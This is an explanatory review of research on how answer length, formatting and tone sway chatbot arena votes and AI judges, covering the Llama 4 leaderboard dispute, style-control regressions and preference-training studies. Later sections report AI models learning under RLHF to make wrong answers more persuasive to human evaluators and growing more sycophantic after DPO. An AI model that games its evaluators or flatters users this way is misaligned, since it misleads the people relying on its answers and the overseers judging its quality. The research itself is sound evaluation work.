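An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was at the centre of a dispute over what arena scores measure. Meta announced the Llama 4 models in April 2025 and cited an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, according to the software developer Simon Willison, who quotes the announcement on his blog. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this score put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The downloadable Maverick was a different version, and users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the leaderboard version.

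LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4. The Decoder reports in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to AI News, a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "a chat optimized version we experimented with". The standard version ranked 32nd on 12 April.

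Comparing the two versions gives better evidence than most arena data of how tuning for human preference can change a ranking. Style control moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. It should have fallen much further if length and Markdown explained its whole advantage over the standard version. Emojis and tone, which style control didn't measure at the time, probably explain some of the remaining advantage, and Arena's later adjustment for them lowered the model's rank. The tuning may also have made the answers more useful to voters.

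But the 30-place gap is not an exact measure of the effect. Meta didn't explain in either statement how the versions' training differed, and The Decoder doesn't specify whether the 32nd place was before or after style control. The Decoder also notes that neighbouring models' scores often differed only slightly. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed uneven quality in the first days after release on implementations that still needed fixing.

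Arena's April 2026 policy requires developers who want a score for an unreleased model to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs. The score therefore applies to a product people can use, but developers can still tune that product to win votes.

### Scale's users and the waiting-time effect

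Other arenas can show whether these patterns depend on Arena's visitors. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, launched one in September 2025. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks users mid-conversation to compare the current model's next answer with another model's. Most users voted only a few times, and 89% had a college education.

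An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. If the side of the screen an answer appeared on did not affect votes, the remaining votes were mostly ties. These raw figures include any effect of better models writing longer answers.

Scale adjusts its rankings for answer length, Markdown and loading time. With all three adjustments, the two models that wrote the longest answers dropped: Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to eighth. GPT-5 Chat took first place. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale adjusted only for Markdown, but stayed ninth with all three adjustments.

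Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that something missing from the regression may explain the pattern. People probably don't enjoy waiting, so loading time may be a proxy for some unmeasured quality of the answer. Length could be one too, so these coefficients may not measure a preference for the features themselves.

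### French votes with more features

The most detailed analysis uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena the French government launched in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. They left out ties and counted only the text on the screen when the user voted.

They fitted each formatting feature alone, then all five together, and finally added length and several measures of language. The table shows how much the odds of winning change when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. An 8.3% increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance of winning to 52%.

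| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |

The estimate for lists in the last column is no longer statistically significant. That column uses about 10,000 fewer votes than the others because some answers lacked a language measure, but the smaller sample isn't why the figures shrink. On exactly the same votes, adding length and language to the regression reduced the increase for bold text from 20.4% to 11.0%.

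Varied vocabulary was more strongly associated with winning than length or any kind of formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, which barely depends on answer length. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning. They don't call this richer language, because more specific or technical terms would also raise the score. Voters who prefer such answers may therefore be responding to their content.

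Extra length was associated with winning mostly among short answers. Among answers below the median length of 691 tokens, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among answers above the median.

Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In the full regression, it raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when the user voted after a single question and by 3.1% after several. The effect of length fell less, from 10.9% to 7.7%. Perhaps users rely on visible structure when they have little else to judge by. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

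### Why the regression can't divide the credit cleanly

On Chatbot Arena in 2024, length had a far larger coefficient than any formatting feature, while in the French data bold text ranked above length. Different voters and newer models could explain part of this contrast. One regression also measures the difference between two answers relative to their combined total, while the other uses the absolute difference, so 28% and 8.3% aren't estimates of the same quantity.

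A larger reason is that the features occur together. Long answers tend to have more headings, bold text and lists, so few votes compare a long plain answer with a short, heavily formatted one, and the estimates of each feature's separate effect depend on those few votes. If two features always rose and fell together, a regression could attribute their whole effect to either one and fit the votes equally well. When features only partly overlap, the regression can separate their effects, but the estimates depend heavily on which other features it includes.

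In the French study, length had the largest coefficient when Zilinskas and colleagues added it to the formatting features. That coefficient shrank substantially only when they added the language measures. One of these is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat. This ratio had an association of −26.3%, part of which is really an association with length. The 8.3% for length therefore excludes the part of its association that the ratio captured.

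The combined effect of style is therefore easier to estimate than the effect of any one part, but the combined adjustment also depends on which features are included. Adjusting only for formatting left the French ratings almost unchanged overall, with a correlation of 0.985 with the originals. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

Individual models can move much further in the rankings. Compar:IA's own website adjusts for length and formatting by default. In July 2026, this adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. In the study's regression, which adjusted for formatting alone and used earlier votes, GPT-5.3 rose only from 45th to 27th.

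### Whether adjusted rankings are better rankings

Few people familiar with these models would expect GPT-5.3 to rank 47th, so the adjusted list looks more believable. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this judgment only compares the ranking with prior expectations. For a more independent check, they compared the French rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of ability.

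Across the 38 models that could be matched to the index, the raw ranking had a rank correlation of 0.717 with it. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and adjusting for everything lowered it to 0.635. On all seven benchmarks tried, the formatting-adjusted ranking agreed slightly less with the test results than the raw ranking did. None of these differences was statistically clear, and several benchmarks covered only 10 to 17 of the models. The index comparison didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it didn't cover the largest changes.

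If style had mainly been hiding which models were more capable, adjusting for it should have raised these correlations. One reason it might not is that more capable models also format more. In the French data, a model's average use of bold text, lists and headers correlated at 0.60 with its raw rating, so adjusting for formatting takes points mostly from highly rated models. Agreement with Arena's rankings did rise slightly after the formatting adjustment, but again by too little to be sure the increase is real. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

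Both kinds of ranking average over voters who may want different things. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one averaged 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings, which start every model at the same score and adjust it a little after each vote.

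Gârbacea and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the overall ranking fails most users. But the average user submitted 59 different prompts, so each model appeared only about six times per user. Rankings from so few votes would differ widely even if all users had identical tastes. The large gap between the two methods, applied to the same votes, also suggests noise. People surely differ in how much detail they want, and a single length coefficient could hide a split between voters who prefer long answers and those who prefer short ones. There are too few votes per user here to show how many voters are in each group.

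### What votes alone can't establish

LMSYS acknowledged the main weakness of style control from the beginning. The analysis is observational, so anything that makes answers both longer and better will look like an effect of length. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question for which one model explains its steps, which lengthens the answer and may also improve it. If voters choose that answer because it is better, the regression still attributes some of their preference to length, and a model that regularly explains its reasoning scores lower than it should.

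The adjustment can also remove too little. Any effect of style that the regression doesn't measure is still counted as substance, as the effects of emojis and tone were before 2025. An adjusted score can therefore overstate or understate how good a model's answers are apart from their style, because the two errors push in opposite directions and nobody knows which is larger.

In 2024, LMSYS said it wanted to run randomized trials on length and Markdown, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment. To test formatting, an arena could show the same answer with its Markdown to some users and as plain text to others, chosen at random, and compare how often it wins. If bold text helps mainly because voters use it as a shortcut when they have little else to judge by, it should make more difference to votes cast after one question than after several.

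Length is harder to randomize because changing an answer's length usually changes its content too, as the padded rewrites of Bharadwaj and colleagues showed. A trial could still randomly assign users to shorter or longer versions and measure which they prefer. But to attribute that preference to length, the researchers would also have to check that both versions contained the same information.

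## Whether preferred answers are more correct

Votes, AI verdicts and reward scores measure which answers are preferred, even when adjusted for length. Checking whether the preferred answers are also more accurate requires tests with known right answers. Some researchers insert errors into answers and measure how much judges penalize them. Others test models on questions with fixed answers before and after preference training.

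### Answers with planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, and edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Half of the versions were about 100 words long and half about 50. Some were correct, some had minor errors such as invented names, and some had major errors, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Others were factually correct but had spelling or grammar mistakes typical of a language learner.

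The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country (the "experts"), GPT-4 and Claude-1. The table gives Elo ratings for six of the twelve versions, on the same scale as Chatbot Arena's scores.

| Version (about 100 words unless marked short) | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
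| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct, spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct, grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

Crowd workers rated a long answer with major errors above a short correct one, and their ratings imply that the long answer would win 58% of the time. Experts had the opposite preference, and their ratings imply that the short correct answer would win 69% of the time. Wu and Aji conclude that judges favor answers with factual errors over answers that are short or have bad grammar, but that doesn't describe the experts. The two AI judges fell in between. They rated an answer with major errors below a short correct one but above one with bad grammar, and they rated an answer with several minor errors above the short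 correct one.

The crowd's ratings may reflect inattention more than taste. They all lie close to the starting value of 1000, and the crowd's agreement with the experts was barely above chance. The experts' ratings are also uncertain, because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Some preference for the 100-word versions is reasonable, especially from the AI judges, whose instructions listed level of detail among the criteria.

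GPT-4 detected more errors than its overall ratings reflected. When Wu and Aji asked it to judge accuracy alone, it rated short correct answers well above long answers with several minor errors (1158 against 993), though it had rated the long ones higher overall. Asking about accuracy separately didn't help the crowd workers, who rated short correct answers about as accurate as short answers with major errors (963 against 955).

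### How AI judges weigh style against correctness

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four newer AI judges for separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then for an overall verdict. The prompt told the judges not to favour longer answers and defined good style as varied and free of unnecessary lists. Across the models compared, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness.

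Feuer and colleagues infer that the judges gave style far more weight than the other criteria, but the correlations alone don't establish this. The models ranged from the very small OPT-125M to versions of GPT, and a much stronger model should do better on both style and correctness. In a further analysis of 12,000 verdicts by GPT-4o, the ratings for correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together. The judge may have formed one general impression of an answer that influenced all three ratings.

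Their rewriting test is more informative. They took answers from a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO, altered every answer in one respect, and measured how much the model's score fell with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Changing one important fact per answer lowered the score by 13%, compared with 63% for making the answers as concise as possible and 96% for making them sarcastic. Some of the penalty for conciseness is probably fair, because the rewriting prompt also removed helpful tips and code comments. A single false sentence can also matter little in a long answer, as in the published example, a plan for building a chatbot, where it concerns how to format the data. Still, it is hard to justify a penalty for brevity almost five times as large as the penalty for a factual error.

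### Accuracy before and after DPO on SOS-Bench

Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark) from existing tests with known answers to measure progress without a judge's preferences. By their count, it contains 19 benchmarks and 152,380 questions in three groups. World knowledge includes facts, mathematics, programming and reasoning. Instruction following covers requirements that a program can check. Safety covers social bias, toxic text and responses to harmful requests. Safety accounts for 85% of the questions, while instruction following has only 740.

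The table shows scores for Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on three different sets of example answers, before and after DPO with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The last column is Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses an AI judge.

| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
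| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's scores rose by half or more in every case, while world knowledge fell by one to two points. The changes in instruction following were smaller than the margin of error, which is about 3.5 points for each score. Safety improved clearly only for the Magpie model. A second table in the paper lists the UltraChat model's safety score after DPO as 46.8 rather than 48.5, which would turn its small gain into a loss. The same table lists the model's initial Arena-Hard-Auto score as 4.4 rather than 9.2.

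That second table also covers four alternatives to DPO. All of them at least doubled the judge's score, but none improved all three SOS-Bench scores. ORPO, which combines imitation and preference training in one objective, slightly raised the scores for world knowledge and instruction following but lowered the safety score by almost five points.

Feuer and colleagues found that larger SFT datasets with more varied prompts raised all three SOS-Bench scores, and by more than DPO did. The abstract on the preprint page of *Style Outweighs Substance* says that SFT, "and not the PO stage" (preference optimization), has the greatest impact. The paper claims only that SFT has a large impact. This is easier to defend because the SFT sets contained 200,000 to 450,000 examples, several times as many as the preference data, and SFT started from a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions.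 The comparison also used only one preference dataset and one model size.

They also overstate their case in claiming that AI judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto scores correlated at 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. Chatbot Arena votes correlated at 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench. All four correlations are positive, though eight models are too few to estimate any of them precisely.

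### Later tests with better and worse results

DPO can produce much larger gains on checkable tasks than it did on SOS-Bench. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports results for two small chat models trained on a preference mixture designed for the 1-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey instructions, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct improved by 9.2 points and Gemma-2-2B-it by 12.1. Their average gains across seven tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and programming were 3.2 and 3.8 points. Some IFEval instructions concern length or layout, so control of formatting is one of the skills it tests.

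The size of the gain depended mostly on the preference data. When a larger model wrote all the winning answers and a smaller model of the same family wrote all the losing ones, Qwen2 gained only 0.6 points on average across five such pairs of models.

*Olmo 3* provides stronger evidence that the preference step itself can improve substance. Its developers tried further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from their DPO data, and every test score fell. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a weaker model's answer, raised performance above the SFT model's. The model therefore learned something from the contrast that it couldn't learn by imitating the better answer. The DPO model was also a better starting point for later reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These pairs relied on the difference in strength between two models, so the gains don't show that training on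 raters' or AI judges' preferences would have worked as well.

In formal reasoning, DPO mainly made correct answers more consistent. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models to write reasoning that a logic solver can check. The 4-billion-parameter SFT and DPO models solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO model alone solved another 25, and the SFT model alone solved another 8. At 27 billion parameters, DPO raised the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 points. In *StatLLaMA* (2026), which covers statistics, DPO left one model's exam score about the same and slightly lowered its score on grade-school mathematics.

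Results on truthfulness are less encouraging. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often seven chat models gave answers with noticeable factual errors before and after ordinary DPO.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% |
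| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% |

After ordinary DPO, the error rate rose for five models and fell for two, but the average stayed at 22%. Chaduvula and colleagues blame preference labels that reward fluent, confident answers regardless of accuracy. They tried swapping the labels when the preferred answer contains a factual error and the rejected one doesn't, and giving extra weight to pairs that differ in accuracy. All seven models then made fewer errors than after ordinary DPO, although Gemma-2-2B still made more than before any of this training.

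GPT-4o mini labelled the training answers and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to give answers that it rates as factual. An outside check supports a real improvement for at least one model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in choosing the single true answer rose from 50.0% to 58.5%.

Labels based on accuracy can reverse the usual length bias. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that more factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements. DPO training on such labels can therefore make answers much shorter, so the paper required the two answers in each training pair to be within about 10% of each other in length.

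A model that can give the right answer may still agree with a user who is wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled during DPO, and that later reinforcement learning did not undo the increase. Training only on pairs labelled by a GPT judge produced less of this behaviour than training only on pairs built from stronger and weaker models, so an AI judge's preferences can't fully explain it.

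### When a short answer is enough

Extra text can't make an answer more correct if one word answers the question completely. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) built YapBench from 304 prompts that need only a short reply. Sixty are unclear, such as a row of emoticons, and call for a brief acknowledgement or a request for clarification. Another 126 ask for a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*, and 118 ask for one line of code.

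For each prompt, Borisov and colleagues wrote the shortest answer they considered correct, clear and sufficient. If this answer has B characters and the model's has L, the excess is max(0, L − B), not counting Markdown symbols. For example, "0" is enough to answer the question about the freezing point of water in Celsius, and an answer that also gives the Fahrenheit value and discusses impurities has an excess of 146 characters. The overall score is the average of the median excesses in the three categories.

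| Model | Overall | Unclear prompts | Facts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 539.8 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

Of the 76 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest excess and GLM-4.5 had the highest. GPT-5 gave the shortest answers of any model to factual questions but long answers to unclear prompts, so an overall score can hide large differences between tasks. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could be due to chance.

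YapBench can't show how much of the excess comes from preference training because it tests only finished products, not the models that preceded them. OpenAI also used human feedback to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, so this training doesn't necessarily produce long answers to simple questions.

Borisov and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct because, they argued, nearly any chat model can handle such easy prompts. But the extra text can introduce errors. In one example, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly names Mercury as the smallest planet but adds that Pluto has a larger diameter, even though it lists Mercury's as 4,879 km and Pluto's as 2,377 km. A test that looked only for the word "Mercury" would mark this answer as correct.

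### Why a flat knowledge score leaves room for better answers

Tests that check only the final answer also miss improvements in the rest of the text. If a model learns to recommend lemon juice before explaining the chemistry when someone asks how to keep cut apples from browning, its score on a multiple-choice test won't improve. Training on 60,000 preference pairs is also unlikely to teach a model many new facts, since it mostly changes which of its possible answers the model gives. The large gains on Arena-Hard-Auto in the SOS-Bench experiment may therefore come from clearer explanations as well as padding.

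A more accurate answer isn't necessarily more useful, either, because a reader who can't tell that it's right may not act on it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people evaluate the answers to 160 questions. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the reward covered the final answer but not the explanation, and many evaluators found the explanations so unconvincing that they marked themselves as unsure.

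When training used an imperfect reward instead of true correctness, approval rose more, but evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often. If the win rate rises while accuracy stays flat, correct answers may have become easier to understand, or wrong ones may have become more persuasive. Researchers can distinguish these by separately recording how often people accept correct and incorrect answers.

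## When a longer answer is a better answer

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* takes the common view that a drop in the length-adjusted score measures how much of the original score came from length rather than quality. That is true only if the extra text was of no use to the reader. Whether it was useful depends on why the longer answers won, and there are at least three possible reasons.

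### Three explanations for the same verdicts

A judge may take an answer's length as a sign of care or knowledge, whatever the text contains. People do this too. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

An answer can also be longer because it includes something useful, such as a warning or an extra step. Or it can be longer because a better model gives better advice and also happens to write more. Cutting the extra text would lose something valuable in the first case but not in the second.

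Suppose a benchmark asks 100 questions about household cleaning. On 50 of them, model A and the baseline give identical answers and each wins half the time. On the other 50, which involve bleach, A gives the same instructions as the baseline but also warns against ever mixing bleach with ammonia or vinegar, which produces toxic gas. A wins 70% of these comparisons, so its raw win rate is 60%.

A's longer answers are better than the baseline's because they might stop someone from being poisoned. But A does better only where its answers are longer, so a simple regression on length attributes its whole advantage to length. Setting the length difference to zero then gives an adjusted win rate of 50%, as if A were no better than the baseline.

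Suppose we replace the warning with an equally long sentence wishing the user luck, and the judge still picks A 70% of the time. The lengths and verdicts haven't changed, so the adjusted win rate is again 50%, but this time it is correct. We therefore can't distinguish the two cases with a regression that uses only length and verdicts.

If length is a by-product, adjusting for it does no harm as long as the better model's answers vary in length for reasons unrelated to their quality. But if the model writes its longest answers on the subjects it knows best, the regression again treats an effect of quality as an effect of length.

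*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) measures how much a structured description of a patient's thinking improves generated case histories, and one of the improvements depended on length. Controlling for word count left 92% to 94% of the effect on how well the histories conveyed the patient's negative appraisals and maladaptive strategies. The effect on how well they conveyed threat collapsed when the histories were equally long. The paper argues that this effect was still real because the additional words described the threat, and cutting them would remove that content.

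*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, found that its judges generally gave longer responses higher sycophancy scores. The correlation was above 0.5 in two categories of prompt, but it was −0.16 where users wanted their egos flattered, because the most sycophantic responses there were short and effusive. A judge that responded only to length would have scored long responses higher there too, which suggests that the judges weren't scoring on length alone. But the audit could not determine whether the judges rewarded length elsewhere or the longer responses really contained more flattery.

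### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues tried to separate these influences by splitting an answer's quality into two parts:

$$Q_e(z\mid x)\propto D_e(z\mid x)+H_e(z\mid x)$$

Here Q is the quality that judge e sees in answer z to prompt x. D is desirability, defined as the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and is meant to be independent of length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy with a formula that John von Neumann developed for quantum mechanics. It usually grows with length.

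The desirability test compared GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with ones it was asked to make biased, contradictory, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail, while keeping the average entropy about the same. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, and each kind of flawed answer lost to the ordinary answers well over half the time. Asking for logical answers raised the win rate. The information mass test used concise and detailed answers, and the win rate rose with the entropy. Ten reward models also scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest.

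In the first experiment, illogical and toxic answers had about as much entropy as good ones, so more information in this sense does not make an answer more useful. In the second, information and length increased together, so the experiment doesn't separate them. Hu and colleagues did separate them by pasting an answer three times, but repetition is an obvious fault. Some judges did prefer Soumik's expanded answers, which were also meant to add no facts.

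Hu and colleagues' reference answers for AdapAlpaca show that the two measures can diverge. GPT-4 Turbo compared each set of these answers with its own original answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested length in words | Average length | Entropy | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
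| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

The last 200 words raised the entropy but lowered the win rate. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for example because they are less consistent. That is plausible, but they didn't measure desirability separately here, so they could attribute any mismatch between entropy and win rate to a change in desirability.

Even a perfect measure of what the judge rewards would not show what readers need. In one example from Hu and colleagues, a user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 Turbo preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. Hu and colleagues say the long answer's information mass artificially inflated its perceived quality, even though their formula treats information as part of quality.

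### What brevity can cost

If longer answers often contain more useful content, asking a model to be brief should make its answers worse in other ways. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* using 12 style instructions that researchers often give to chatbots, such as "concise", "expert" and "friendly". Three models replied to opening messages from 200 conversations, with and without each instruction. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then judged which of the two replies showed more of each trait.

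Replies written under the instruction to be concise won only 23.2% of comparisons on helpfulness and 25.6% on expertise. The instruction to be efficient also shortened replies, but those replies won 33.8% of comparisons on helpfulness. Replies written under the instruction to be expert were usually longer, yet the judge rated them more efficient 66% of the time.

Cho and colleagues then tried to get both concision and expertise from Llama-3-8B. They either prompted it for both, or prompted it only for concision and used activation steering, which alters the model's internal activations, to push it towards expertise. The table shows win rates against replies written without a style instruction.

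| Instruction | More concise | More expert |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 81.2% | 28.1% |
| Expert | 47.9% | 70.9% |
| Concise and expert | 48.2% | 70.9% |
| Concise, with steering towards expertise | 36.7% | 66.0% |

Asking for both gave almost the same result as asking only for expertise. Cho and colleagues suggest that an expert answer needs a minimum length, which would make length a route. But the judge may associate longer replies with expertise, which would make length a cue. No people rated the replies, and nobody checked whether the concise ones left out anything important. The trade-off may also be partly a limitation of small models, since the style instructions had only weak effects on GPT-5-mini in task-oriented conversations.

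Researchers disagree in the same way about reward models. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) divided test pairs from the WebGPT data by whether raters had preferred the longer answer. Two existing corrections for length bias reduced the error rate from 64% to between 37% and 39% where the shorter answer had won, but raised it from 19% to about 45% where the longer answer had won. Bu and colleagues call this overcorrection because some questions need detail, such as a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old. They contrast that request with a question about what makes garlic spicy.

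Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found a similar trade-off with their own correction but consider it a sign of success. A reward model that always picks the longer answer is right on every pair where the longer answer won, regardless of content. Losing accuracy on those pairs, which made up 58% of their test data, may therefore only mean that the model has stopped using length as a shortcut.

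The error rates fit both interpretations because both studies grouped the pairs by which answer won rather than why. Bu and colleagues' argument would be stronger if people had decided which questions needed detail before seeing any answers.

### When lists and headings help the reader

Formatting can also help the reader or only make an answer look better. A numbered list suits steps the reader has to follow in order, and a table suits options the reader has to compare. A heading over a two-sentence answer about cut apples only makes it look organized. Bullet points can even hide a gap in an argument, because they let the writer leave out how one point leads to the next.

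The best evidence on what readers gain comes from trials of health information rather than chatbot answers. In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) randomly assigned 2,305 UK residents to a simple table or prose containing the same facts about antibiotics or flu vaccines. Table readers scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on 12 comprehension questions, which participants answered with the information still in front of them. If scores were normally distributed, about 65% of table readers would score above the average prose reader. Table readers also remembered slightly more about six weeks later. But they didn't feel better informed than prose readers or trust the information more.

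People remembered slightly less from bullet points than from a story in *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* (Freeman, Tanase and colleagues, 2024). The trial presented facts about a fictional drug to 1,309 people, either as bullet points or as a story about someone investigating the drug for a friend. Story readers scored 5.80 out of 10 for memory, against 5.55 for bullet-point readers, but took an average of 3.6 minutes to read the text, compared with 2.3. Comprehension was about the same, at 3.06 out of 5 for the story and 3.01 for the bullet points, although story readers rated their own understanding higher.

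Readers in one trial understood more but did not feel better informed, while those in the other felt they understood more even though their comprehension had not improved. A vote for a formatted answer is therefore weak evidence that the formatting helped.

Tables don't always help, either. A systematic review, *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, describes three comparisons of tables with prose. In one, 85% of table readers answered correctly, compared with 72% of prose readers. The other two found no significant difference. The review also found that people generally understood displays with less information better, so adding facts can make an answer less useful even if every fact is relevant.

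Some readers may benefit from formatting more than others. In *Modifications to consent documentation with adults with communication disorders following brain injury*, a small exploratory study, participants commonly said that bullet points made lists of side effects or tasks more straightforward. One participant only skimmed a one-page document because it had so much text.

### What an experiment would have to measure

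The main reason to adjust for length is that developers can easily raise a raw win rate, as Dubois and colleagues did just by asking models for more detail. Extra text also takes time to read and can introduce errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) proposes three reasons why longer answers may be less accurate: one mistake can lead to others, a longer text is harder to keep coherent, and a model may run out of reliable facts and add less reliable ones.

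Adjusting for length also doesn't have to remove all the credit for useful additions. Chatbot Arena uses a single length coefficient for all models, so if a model's extra sentences win more votes than extra length usually does, the model keeps credit for the difference.

One argument against adjusting for length is that it can erase an improvement that matters, as the bleach example shows. A developer who trained a model to maximize the adjusted score would have little reason to include the warning. It's also unclear what answers of equal length would look like. Model A could drop the warning, or the baseline could add a sentence, but either change would alter the answer's quality as well as its length. The regression's prediction doesn't correspond to any particular pair of answers.

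An experiment could settle much of this by varying length and content separately. For each question, researchers would prepare four answers: a brief and a wordy version, each with and without an important fact. *The Granularity Gap* likewise recommends controlling length by design instead of correcting for it afterwards. Rewriting answers can accidentally change other qualities, so the researchers could use the method in *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which rewrites each answer twice to correct for the effects of rewriting.

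Each participant would get one answer and have to use it to make a decision, such as which cleaning products are safe to combine. Other people and AI judges would compare the answers in pairs. If judges preferred wordy answers that didn't help participants choose correctly, they would be using length as a cue for quality, and adjusting for length would be justified. If the added fact improved both the verdicts and the choices, and wordiness improved neither, the adjustment would remove real quality. To test whether length is a by-product of quality, researchers could shorten a better model's answers without removing any facts and see whether they still won as often.

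The answer will probably be a mixture that varies by judge and question type. Researchers could then repeat the practical task with answers from many models and check whether raw or adjusted win rates better predict how well people perform the task.

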